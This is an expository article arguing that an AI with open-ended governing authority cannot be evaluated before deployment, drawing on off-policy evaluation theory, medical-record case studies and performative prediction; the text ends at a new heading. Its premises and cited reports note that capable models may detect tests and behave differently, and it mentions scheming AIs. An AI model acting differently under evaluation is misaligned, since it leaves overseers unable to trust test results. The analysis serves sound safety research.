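# Why a world-governing AI policy cannot be evaluated before deployment

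## What a world-governing policy is and what testing it would require

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has observed. A world-governing policy, or governing policy for short, is the policy of an artificial intelligence (AI) with open-ended authority over the world's main institutions and resources. No such AI exists. Evaluating its policy before deployment would mean working out, before the AI has any real authority, how good or bad the outcomes would be if it governed.

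Several fields bear on whether anyone could do that. Statisticians have studied how to judge one way of acting from the records of another, economists and computer scientists have studied predictions that alter what they predict, and safety engineers have studied how much confidence a run of clean tests can support. A governing policy causes trouble for all of them, because its actions would change the people, institutions and records by which anyone could judge it. (A law or a government programme is a public policy, which is a different thing.)

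### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible AI systems far more capable than humans into types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom did not think the types differ much in what they could ultimately achieve, since each can more or less emulate the others, but they call for different precautions.

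A governing policy belongs to a sovereign, but most conceivable sovereigns govern nothing. The reading-group guide counts even an AI with an ordinary office job as a sovereign, provided it makes its own decisions. A governing AI differs from other sovereigns in the reach of its authority and in having a task that never ends. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page from a wiki on AI safety, distinguishes tasks that end from tasks that do not. An AI can finish a bounded task, such as painting one car pink, with limited effort in a limited region of space and time, and further effort does not improve the result. A sovereign could always do more to make the world go well, so there is never a completed piece of work for an examiner to review.

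Arbital's case for building task-bound systems first is partly that they are easier to check. Such a system can query its users before and during the job, and describing a safe way to do one job may be simpler than describing everything people value. In the discussion under the page, one participant thinks it more than 50% likely that building a sovereign, and knowing that you have built one, is much harder than doing the same for a genie that submits its plans to people. The other participant objects that a genie needs a human in every medium- or long-term decision, which will soon become impractical. That objection is a large part of why people still consider sovereigns. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* starts from the same problem, that refusing to defer to AI systems becomes uncompetitive as they improve. In that essay, full deference means that AIs do virtually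 all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions.

Asking the AI what it will do, as a shortcut to testing it, could miss the details that would alarm people. Bostrom considered a preview function, with which a genie or a sovereign describes what it will do before doing it. *Superintelligence 15* argues that because the future is large and a description is short, the AI has to select what to mention. If it is wrong about what people value, and does not know how it is wrong, it has no way to identify the details that would alarm them.

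### The dispute of November 2026

The prospect of giving such power to AI became a public dispute on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that a consensus had formed among some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, and that keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had both publicly supported keeping people in charge. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios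 that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to attribute such a view to him. He said the reporting blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting an AI system complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" and described his view of AI completing such tasks as "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). Axios stood by its report.

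None of these executives publicly favours a governing AI, but some people in the industry expect one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governing bodies and companies. He said in a lecture that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed builder at a large AI laboratory who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option. That is one person's remark, though Teslo found the attitude common in San Francisco.

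Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is similar to Arbital's distinction between open-ended and bounded work. He objects to AI government on grounds of legitimacy and self-determination, so even a perfect evaluation would not remove his objection. The argument from self-driving cars, however, depends on evaluation. It works for cars because people can count accidents over a great many trips, nearly all of which end safely. Judging whether comparable evidence could exist for an AI government requires more exact terms.

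### Value, horizon and deployment

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual mathematical definition of a policy, a function π from the current state of the world to a probability for each available action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a more general setting, in which a policy's value depends on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. The general setting suits governing better because no government knows the complete state of the world.

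The value of a policy is the expected total score of the outcomes that follow if that policy is in charge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) the symbol for this quantity is $J(\pi)$. Written out step by step, it is:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r(S_1, A_1) + r(S_2, A_2) + \dots + r(S_N, A_N) \,\big]$$

Here $S_n$ is the situation at step $n$, $A_n$ is the action the policy takes in it, $r$ is the score for that action in that situation, and $N$ is the last step. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the ways chance events might turn out. The subscript π means that this average is over the situations that arise when π itself acts. Most of the difficulty of testing the policy comes from this, because those situations may be quite unlike the ones that arose when anyone else was acting.

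Suppose that a policy runs a reservoir for two years. In the first year it can release a lot of water, for a score of 8, or save water, for a score of 5. In the second year the score is 10 if the reservoir is full and 2 if it is low. After a year of saving, the reservoir is full with probability 0.9. After a year of releasing, that probability is 0.3. The two policies then have these values:

$$J(\text{save}) = 5 + (0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2) = 14.2$$

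$$J(\text{release}) = 8 + (0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 2) = 12.4$$

Saving is better. A judge who stopped after one year would have preferred releasing, by 8 to 5.

The horizon is the number of successive decisions over which one judges a policy, two in this example. When a task has no end, the sum can grow without limit, so researchers usually shrink later scores by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers the rule of thumb that the scores that matter lie within roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which means a discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of about 100 steps. For a policy that makes one decision a day, that is a little over three months, and an outcome a year away keeps less than 3% of its weight. An effective horizon of a century of daily decisions would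 require a γ of about 0.99997.

This tilt towards the near term is called discounting bias. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that a fixed horizon avoids it and suits tasks with a known endpoint or a fixed duration. Governing has no known endpoint or fixed duration. In the reservoir example, releasing comes out ahead at any discount factor below 0.625, so whoever sets the discount factor can choose which option comes out ahead.

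Deployment means giving the policy real authority, as opposed to testing it, simulating it or asking it for advice. But advice can amount to deployment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world as already an agent, whose actions are pieces of text. If a cabinet always follows such a system's advice, the system's policy is governing, even if it has no constitutional authority. Advice remains distinct from deployment only as long as someone can refuse it and sometimes does.

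### What an ordinary test relies on

A chess engine is about as easy to test as a policy can be. Testers run it through thousands of games on the same board and under the same rules it will meet in a tournament. Those rules do not change when an engine becomes strong, and everybody agrees on what a win is. The engine chooses its moves the same way whether or not the game counts, and after a loss the testers can start another game.

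With an agent that files tax returns, each of these conveniences holds only roughly. Testers can use old returns and the tax authority's assessments of them, though few will come from unusual households. The law changes from year to year, but the agent has little effect on it while few people use the agent. If a million copies all claimed the same aggressive deduction, legislators might well abolish it. An auditor can work out the correct tax, though some cases are open to dispute. A capable agent could conceivably take more care over a return that looked like a test, and a reviewer would have to compare practice returns with real ones to find out. A mistake leads to a penalty and an amended return, but the taxpayer, the authority and the tester all remain in place to learn from it.

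A governing policy that ran the reservoir would also set the price of grain downstream, decide which towns may grow, fund the schools that teach children what a river is for, and appoint the office that measures the water. The logbooks of past dam operators contain nothing like this. A low reading after ten years could reflect a drought or a new definition of "low". Whether or not residents were satisfied, the AI's own decisions would have helped form their opinions. The AI never controlled a real dam in rehearsals, so nobody would have seen what it does when it controls all of them. If things went badly, no one outside would have the authority to take the dam back.

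### The argument in numbered premises

The case for the claim that nobody can evaluate a governing policy before deployment goes as follows.

1. No existing records and no test world contain, often enough, the situations and actions that a governing policy would produce. (Statisticians call the missing condition coverage.)
2. A governing policy would change the world it acts in, so measurements from before deployment describe a world that deployment replaces. (The name for this effect is performativity.)
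3. There is no agreed score for the outcomes, and no ground truth, meaning an observed and accepted fact against which to check a verdict on them.
4. A capable AI may be able to tell a test from real authority, so its behaviour in the test need not match its behaviour in use.
5. Some failures of a governing policy would be impossible to survive or reverse, so the first critical try would also be the last.
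6. To evaluate a policy before deployment, one needs relevant records or a faithful test world, a world that stays put, an agreed score, the same behaviour in test and in use, and failures that people can survive.
7. Therefore nobody can evaluate a governing policy before deployment.

The first five premises describe the missing conditions, and premise 6 is that the policy cannot be evaluated without them. A critic could accept all the other premises but reject premise 6, for instance by arguing that a partial substitute for a missing condition is good enough.

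People who test far more modest systems already have worries of this kind. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, sometimes because the test setting differs materially from the real world. Some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the report's press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The LessWrong version of Redwood Research's essay on deference, *How do we more safely defer to AIs*, mostly assumes that the AIs are not schemers and that nothing else makes behavioural tests very misleading. Those assumptions help isolate the rest of the problem, but they also take for granted one of the conditions in dispute.

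Making a test safe can make it less informative. *Nobody knows how to reliably test for AI safety* describes the common practice of testing an AI in a sandbox, a restricted setting where it can do no real harm. The restrictions also make the test unlike the use that people care about, and the difference grows with the authority the AI is meant to have. In *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio accept that some AI systems may be impossible to test safely and argue that governance frameworks should address that possibility.

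### Three conclusions of different strength

"Cannot evaluate" in the last line of the argument can mean at least three things, and the reservoir example distinguishes them. Suppose the operators have only ever saved water. Their records then establish the 0.9 chance of a full reservoir after saving, but not the chance after a release. If that unknown chance is $p$, the value of releasing is $8 + 10p + 2(1-p) = 10 + 8p$.

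The weakest conclusion is that nobody can estimate the policy's value without untestable assumptions. Releasing is worth 12.4 if $p$ is 0.3 and 16.4 if $p$ is 0.8, but the operators' records would be identical in both cases. Any single estimate therefore depends on a belief about $p$ that nobody can check against those records. The same holds for a governing policy if $J(\pi)$ differs between two possible worlds in which people could gather exactly the same evidence before deployment.

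A stronger conclusion is that nobody can find a bound tight enough to justify deployment. It is stronger because a bound can justify a choice even when nobody can estimate that choice's value. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, releasing is worth between 10 and 18 whatever anyone assumes about rainfall. Saving is worth 14.2, which is inside that range, so the bound does not settle the choice. If saving were worth only 9, the same bound would justify releasing, even though nobody could say what releasing was worth.

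How tight the bound must be depends on the stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that where people need very high confidence, testing alone is not enough and thorough understanding is also required. A world-governing policy would surely need that much confidence, since its worst possible outcomes may include some from which nobody recovers.

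Evidence from before deployment would carry some information if there were even one test that bad governing policies fail more often than good ones. The strongest conclusion, that this evidence carries no information, requires every possible test result to be exactly as likely from a good policy as from a bad one. Partial information can also be useful. If engineers could show from the local rainfall that $p$ is below 0.525, the operators would know that saving is better without learning the exact value of $p$.

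Opponents of deployment need only show that, even with the information tests provide, the range of possible values includes outcomes that nobody should risk. Defenders have to narrow that range. Where the evidence isn't enough to narrow it, they have to state the assumption they are relying on and give a reason to believe it.

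## Estimating a policy from records of other policies

One way to narrow the range is to study the recorded results of the many decisions governments have already made. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy, the target policy, from records made while another policy, the logging policy, was acting. People use it where trying the new policy would be dangerous or illegal. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) gives the examples of flying a helicopter in a new way, which may crash it, and testing a treatment that law or ethics rules out.

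### Weighting the records

Suppose the reservoir operators had kept records of many two-year runs and had begun a random 20% of them by releasing water. To estimate the value of releasing, an analyst can discard the runs that began with saving and count each of the others 1/0.2 = 5 times, so that the 20 or so release runs in every 100 stand in for all 100. The estimate is correct on average (12.4 in the original example), and the analyst doesn't need to know how rain fills the reservoir.

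This method is importance sampling. When a policy makes several decisions in a row, the analyst works out one ratio for each decision and multiplies the ratios together. If π is the target policy and μ the logging policy, a record of $N$ decisions gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(A_1 \mid S_1)}{\mu(A_1 \mid S_1)} \times \frac{\pi(A_2 \mid S_2)}{\mu(A_2 \mid S_2)} \times \dots \times \frac{\pi(A_N \mid S_N)}{\mu(A_N \mid S_N)}$$

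Each record's weight is a product of factors, one for each recorded action. Each factor is the probability that the target policy would take that action in the recorded situation, divided by the probability that the logging policy would take it. The chances of rain, recession and everything else outside the policy's control are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The analyst multiplies each record's total score by its weight and averages over all the records.

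The analyst has to know the logging probabilities, and the logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action the target would take. The records must also include every circumstance that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If the operators released water only when they had privately heard that storms were coming, releasing will look better than it is, a problem statisticians call confounding.

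Even when all of that holds, the multiplication causes trouble. Suppose that at each of 20 decisions the logging policy picks the target's action half the time. A record then follows the target throughout with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576. Such a record has a weight of 1,048,576, and every other record has a weight of zero. If researchers collect exactly 1,048,576 records, they should expect one match, but the chance of having no match at all is

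$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}\right)^{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.37$$

If no records match, the estimate is zero, however good or bad the target policy is. There is a 37% chance of exactly one match, in which case the whole estimate depends on one record's score. The researchers need about 3.1 million records to have a 95% chance of at least one match, and about three of those records will count toward the estimate.

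*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a small example. The target policy keeps an engine while its mileage is low and replaces it when the mileage is high. The logging policy chooses between keeping and replacing at random, with equal probability. Only one of twelve logged histories, each four decisions long, matches the target policy throughout. That history has a score of 2.224 and a weight of 16, so the estimate is 16 × 2.224 / 12, or 2.97, while the true value is 2.05. A common correction is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, but here that gives 2.224, the score of the one matching history. In simulations with ten decisions per history, 21 of 40 logs contained no complete match, so the corrected estimate is undefined for those logs.

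### Models, corrections and reweighted states

An analyst can fit a model of value instead of relying on records that match the target policy at every step. The analyst first uses the records to estimate how much the last decision adds to the score in each situation, then uses those estimates to value the second-to-last decision, and so on back to the start. This method uses every record, including those that diverge from the target policy after one step. But the analyst has to assume that the model has the right form. If it doesn't, more records will make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer without correcting it.

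A doubly robust estimator combines a model with weighting. For a single decision it takes the form

$$\hat{q}(S, \pi) + \frac{\pi(A \mid S)}{\mu(A \mid S)}\,\big(R - \hat{q}(S, A)\big)$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the model's prediction and $R$ is the recorded score. The estimate starts from what the model predicts for the target policy, and weighting only has to correct the model's mistakes on the recorded actions. If either the model or the logging probabilities are right, the estimate is right on average. A right average can still hide large errors in any one estimate. In one of Rawat's simulations, with the correct model but wrong logging probabilities, the bias was too small to distinguish from zero and yet the typical error was 6.4, against 0.8 when both were correct. When both were wrong, the estimate was too high by 1.7 on average.

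Another method reweights situations instead of whole histories. Suppose two reservoirs reach the same water level in June, one after a wet spring and the other after months of careful saving. If only the level affects what happens next, the records from either reservoir after June are evidence about both. The analyst needs only the ratio between how often the target policy would reach that level and how often the logging policy reached it, so no record has to match from beginning to end. The method assumes that the recorded situation includes everything from the past that still affects the future. If that assumption is false, the analyst has to weight whole histories.

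Rawat compared these methods on a simulated programme of home visits to families, using 500 records of 64 decisions each. The last column gives the typical error as a multiple of the true value.

| Method | Main assumption besides coverage and no confounding | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Known logging probabilities | 2.85 |
| Doubly robust | Correct model or correct logging probabilities | 1.24 |
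| Reweighted situations | The recorded situation is a sufficient summary of the past | 0.13 |
| Fitted model | Correct model | 0.03 |

The methods with the strongest assumptions did best because their assumptions were true in this simulation. Families had only five possible levels of need, and the current level determined the probabilities of the next. In the same simulation, the variance of the weights rose from 2.8 at four decisions to 5.8 billion at 64. When Rawat estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated histories, the estimate was lower for 64 decisions than for 32, although the true variance is higher at 64. The histories responsible for most of the variance were so rare that the sample contained none of them. An analyst with real records could therefore see moderate weights and wrongly conclude that the estimate of the policy is reliable.

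### Why good coverage may not be enough

Coverage can fail because the relevant records are rare, in which case the analyst can in principle collect more. It can also fail because the logging policy never took some action, and then no quantity of its records will help, as with the reservoir operators who only ever saved water.

Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on the worst-case error of any estimator, and this bound rises with the chance that the records contain none of the target policy's actions. The bound applies to the example with 20 decisions if we treat each sequence of 20 as a single action whose score is unrelated to the scores of other sequences. With a 37% chance of no match, the typical error in the worst case is then at least 30% of the range of possible scores.

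In practice, scores are rarely so unrelated. A policy that differs from the target in one decision out of 20 may well score about the same. To use such similarities, analysts choose a function class, a set of candidate formulas for value, and call the class correct if it contains the true formula. In ordinary prediction, a correct class and varied data are enough to estimate the formula. If house prices are a weighted sum of ten features, analysts can estimate the weights from a moderate number of varied sales.

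Estimating a policy this way can fail badly when the policy makes a sequence of decisions. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assumed that the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the records cover those features as evenly as possible. They proved that, in some worlds, any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^N$ records, where $N$ is the number of decisions. With ten features and 20 decisions, that is about 95 trillion. Ordinary regression works for a single decision, but in a sequence, estimates are passed backwards from the last decision to the first, and an error can grow by some factor at every step. According to Wang and colleagues, records from a policy close to the target would help, as would a much stronger assumption about the features.

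*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) showed that even covering the situations themselves, which is stronger than covering the features, does not solve the problem. In its construction, every situation and action that any policy could reach appears in the records at least a sixteenth as often as that policy would produce it. The function class has only two members and is correct for all policies. The number of records needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible situations, which has no upper limit. One cause is over-coverage, meaning that the records also include situations no policy could reach. These create misleading correlations that the analyst cannot untangle.

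Foster and colleagues' main theorems concern finding a good policy, though they note that the construction extends to evaluating a given one. The construction also relies on rather unnatural records. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both limitations by studying evaluation directly and allowing the analyst complete histories from a single logging policy, with good coverage and a correct function class. In some worlds the number of records needed still grows exponentially with the horizon. The difficulty arises when no function in the class distinguishes two situations that lead to different futures. If there are very many situations, each appears at most once in the records, so the analyst can do no better than treat the two as the same. Once they are merged, coverage may be very poor.

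### Jajoo's two lanes

*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent moves along a grid with two lanes that look identical to the agent. At each step it can continue in its lane, pass through the upper gate, which always puts it in lane 0, or pass through the lower gate, which always puts it in lane 1. At the end it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 if it is in lane 0 and 3/4 if it is in lane 1. Otherwise it receives nothing.

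There are two candidate worlds, which differ only in where an agent goes if its first action is to continue. It enters lane 0 in one world and lane 1 in the other. The target policy always continues, so it stays in the lane it first enters for the whole journey. Its value is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other. To evaluate the policy, the analyst only has to find out which world is real.

The logging policy first chooses among the three actions with equal probability. After that, it continues with probability 2/3 if it has never used a gate, and otherwise chooses the gate it used last with probability 2/3. Each of the other two actions has probability 1/6. By ordinary standards the coverage is excellent, since every action always has a probability of at least 1/6 and the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time after the first step.

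But once the agent passes through any gate, its lane depends only on the gate, and all trace of the first step is gone. A record tells the two worlds apart only if the agent continued at every step, which has the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{N-2}$$

For a horizon of 4 that is about one record in seven. For a horizon of 24 it is about one in 22,000.

Jajoo calculated how many records the best possible estimator needs to be right 90% of the time. This estimator is given full descriptions of both candidate worlds and both policies, and has unlimited computing power. It needs 43 records at a horizon of 4 and 143,982 at a horizon of 24. Each additional step multiplies the requirement by about 1.5. Jajoo then simulated the journeys action by action, with 512 sets of records at each of six horizons. The estimator failed on 8.6% to 10.2% of the sets, close to the predicted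 10%. A computer proof checker has verified the main theorems.

If the target policy itself can be run, seven fresh runs are enough at any horizon, because every run preserves the evidence. An analyst relying on the logging policy's records needs more of them, because most of that policy's runs destroy the evidence. By the probabilities above, about six of the 43 records at the short horizon are informative on average, and about six of the 143,982 at the long one, so the analyst needs roughly the same amount of relevant evidence in each case. In another variation, Jajoo revealed the agent's lane just after the first step, and four records from the original logging policy were then enough.

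Jajoo's example shows that an analyst can have many records of a situation and still learn nothing from them about the target policy, if the logging policy usually reaches that situation in a way that erases the relevant cause. Something similar could easily happen in politics. Suppose an analyst wants to know what a country would be like after fifty years of one uninterrupted economic plan, but every government on record abandoned its plan at the next election. There might be abundant data on each year of such plans and on every kind of economic condition, but almost none on what the plan does without interruption.

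### What happened with medical records

Intensive care is among the most closely studied real applications. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 patients. They had an algorithm learn a policy that chose among 25 combinations of doses of the two treatments every four hours, then tried to evaluate it on 3,855 patients they had set aside.

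On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had received the treatment the learned policy would have given throughout their stay. Those 25 had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for patients in general, because a short stay leaves fewer decisions on which the doctors and the policy could differ. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

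With so few matches, bad policies can look good. On one weighted estimate, never treating anybody appeared to be better than every other policy, including the doctors' own, because the only patients who matched it were those the doctors had left untreated, and they mostly weren't very ill. The fitted model was too optimistic. On the scale that Gottesman and colleagues used, the doctors' policy scored about 30, and a policy under which every patient survived would score about 50. The learned policy scored 70 under the fitted model, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

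These problems affected the debate over the AI Clinician, a well-known system for recommending sepsis treatment. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), which defended the system, granted that "little inference can be drawn" where its choices differ from the doctors' choices. Analysts also have to estimate the logging probabilities, because nobody knows how likely a doctor was to choose some other dose. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) estimated the value of both the AI Clinician and a policy of giving no drugs under four different models of how doctors behave. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) abandoned statistical off-policy evaluation for sepsis, partly because an obviously bad policy could get a very high estimate.

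Later work has better methods but still lacks enough relevant records. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. The effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would carry as much information, was about 94, or 0.21% of the total. A long horizon could not explain this, because there were only two decisions per patient. Doctors had also used the six treatments unevenly, giving the most common one to 58.9% of patients and the least common to 1.7%.

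Rhee therefore relied on a fitted model. At first, a learned policy scored better than the doctors, by a margin that chance would produce about twice in 10,000 tries. But the score was based on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. After Rhee adjusted the score for that, the apparent gain fell by three quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero. An evaluation can therefore go wrong because of the choice of score as well as a lack of matching records.

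Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, designed a policy that would be easier to evaluate. A language model that has learned from doctors' decisions proposes several doses, and a separate numerical model picks one. Because the proposals resemble what doctors do, the policy cannot stray far from the records. A doubly robust estimate of its advantage over the doctors was 0.214, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Pei and colleagues also had to cap fewer extreme weights than for a policy that took the dose with the highest estimated value. These results suggest that off-policy evaluation can be useful for a policy that makes modest changes to existing practice, though they are still estimates from old records and not outcomes in new patients.

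### One history and no precedent

Sepsis treatment is easier to evaluate from records than a governing policy is. Thousands of patients pass through intensive care, what happens to one has little effect on another, and each stay lasts days. The world has had one history. An analyst could treat countries as separate records, but there are only about 200, and they affect one another through trade, imitation and invasion.

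Even if past governments closely resembled the governing policy, few of their records would match it completely. Suppose a government made one decision a week and, generously, had a 99% chance each time of doing what the governing policy would have done. Over 20 years, or 1,040 decisions, the chance of a complete match is $0.99^{1040}$, or about one in 35,000. Real governments make far more than one decision a week, which makes a complete match even less likely.

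The logging probabilities are also unknown, and they are harder to estimate than in medicine, where analysts can at least compare many doctors who treated similar patients. Nobody can say how likely a particular cabinet was to devalue its currency in a particular week, or whether "devaluing" in one century was the same action as in another. Governments also tend to take drastic measures when things are already going badly, just as doctors give the most aggressive treatment to the sickest patients. An analyst who ignores this could wrongly conclude from the historical record that emergency powers cause emergencies.

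The most serious gap is that a governing policy would take actions no ruler has taken, such as setting policy for every country at once or negotiating separately with each of several billion citizens on the same afternoon. The logging probability of such an action is zero, so the ratio in the weight is undefined. A fitted model would still produce a number, but that number would come from the model's assumptions about untried actions. The gap affects familiar actions too. Governments have raised fuel taxes before, but no records exist of an AI that nobody can vote out raising one, and people may respond to that quite differently.

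So for historical records, the weakest of the three conclusions is correct, that nobody can use them to estimate a governing policy's value without untestable assumptions.

### Are the bounds only worst cases?

A critic could reply that the theorems don't show that the actual world is one of the bad ones. A lower bound of this kind shows only that, among all the worlds that meet certain conditions, there is at least one where every estimator fails. Jajoo likewise describes the two-lane grid as an illustration of a worst-case family, not of typical navigation tasks.

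*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives a positive result for the case in which the target policy's value is a weighted sum of known features. It defines a new measure of coverage, $C$, which follows how the features change from one step to the next and is smaller when coverage is better. Once there are enough records, the error of a standard estimation method is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $m$ is the number of records. Four times as many records therefore halve the guaranteed error, and if $C$ is moderate there is no exponential explosion. This is consistent with the lower bounds, because $C$ is enormous in the worlds that produce an explosion.

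A health trial called HeartSteps shows that the right structure can make a real evaluation feasible. As Rawat recounts, researchers randomized whether to send activity suggestions to the phones of 44 inactive adults, five times a day for 42 days. Whenever a person was available, the probability of sending a suggestion was 0.6, so the logging probabilities were known exactly. Somebody available at all 210 moments would have had about one chance in $10^{46}$ of receiving a suggestion every time, so it was impractical to wait for records that matched a policy completely. Analysts instead reweighted situations, described by features such as recent step counts, location and weather. From 37 people they got usable estimates for three policies. Sending suggestions only at home or work led to an estimated 55 more steps than sending none in the half hour after each decision, although the 95% interval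 for the difference just included zero.

The objection is right that the lower bounds do not prove that evaluating a governing policy is impossible. They do show that a large archive and a flexible enough model do not guarantee a reliable estimate. Anyone who offers an estimate therefore has to name the further structure that makes it trustworthy and explain why the world has that structure.

If the effects of early decisions fade, a property called forgetting, short stretches of history can stand in for long ones. Jajoo mentions positive results that rely on this. Some effects of government probably do fade, such as those of a badly timed subsidy. But others do not, such as the extinction of a species or the abolition of a parliament, and these account for much of what people fear from a governing AI. Forgetting also doesn't help evaluate actions without precedent, which are missing from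 the records even if the world isn't specially designed to make estimation hard.

### What history can show about separate measures

Another objection is that people do learn from history. Many countries have raised tobacco taxes, introduced vaccination programmes or made their central banks independent, and researchers can compare them with countries that have not. A governing policy would consist largely of such measures, so it seems unreasonable to say that history provides no evidence about it.

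Much of this is correct. Estimating the effect of one measure over a few years is close to the single-decision case, in which the exponential bounds do not apply. Coverage can be good, because many governments have tried the measure and many have not. Confounding is a problem, but economists and epidemiologists have ways of reducing it. Sometimes chance or an arbitrary rule decided who got the measure first, which also helps. Gottesman and colleagues similarly defend the use of medical records, which they call a gold mine. They say that ignoring these records would be like telling a doctor to learn nothing from colleagues.

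Evidence from before deployment still provides some information about a proposed governing policy. If the policy would end childhood vaccination, for example, the historical record gives good reason to expect more measles deaths. An examiner could reject some policies on such grounds without estimating their total value.

Approving a policy is harder, because its value need not be the sum of the values of its parts. A generous unemployment benefit, for example, may work well alongside strict employment rules and badly without them. Suppose a government can adopt or reject each of 20 measures. If their effects add up, 20 good studies, one for each measure, are enough to determine the value of every combination. If the effects interact, there are also 190 pairs of measures to consider, and 1,048,576 combinations in all. Historical studies mostly measure the effect of one change while nearly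 everything else stays the same, but a governing policy could change nearly everything together, including how people respond to it.

To infer the effects of a whole policy from those of separate measures, researchers therefore have to assume that the interactions between measures are small, or at least that they know which ones matter. This assumption is reasonable when someone adds one or two measures to an existing system. It becomes less reasonable with each further change, and researchers can't check it for a complete replacement because there are no records of one.

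Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only actions that doctors have taken and policies that stay close to existing practice. They do not expect old records to reveal a wonderful treatment that nobody has tried, but they think an algorithm could help doctors match the best of their peers more consistently. The same advice would suit an AI that advises governments or runs a single agency. Doing familiar things with fewer mistakes could be very valuable, and historical records could provide much of the evidence for it. But an AI limited to actions governments have already tried, in combinations close to those they have used, would not have the open-ended authority of a governing policy.

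## When the policy changes the world it acts in

Off-policy evaluation assumes that the new policy would act in the same world that produced the records. Performativity, a policy's effect on the world it acts in, breaks that assumption. This effect is easiest to see in predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital cases. In one, a model predicts that a patient about to go home will soon be back, so staff arrange extra care and the patient stays well. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. Judged by the outcomes, the first prediction was wrong and the second was right, but the first patient might well have come back without the extra care, and the second might have lived with treatment.

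### The distribution map

Machine learning usually treats the source of its data as fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces this fixed source with a function called the distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The function takes the adjustable numbers that define a model, θ, and gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results once people act on that model. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky will charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Two banks with different models could therefore see different default rates among the same applicants.

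The performative risk of a model is its average error in the world that it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,\big]$$

$Z$ is a case, such as one loan applicant with the eventual outcome, and the loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on it. The model appears twice in the formula, as the thing being tested and as a cause of the test data. An ordinary test uses data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ is the model in use when the data was collected, so it can give the wrong loss for $\theta$ even if it is carried out perfectly.

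### When retraining settles down

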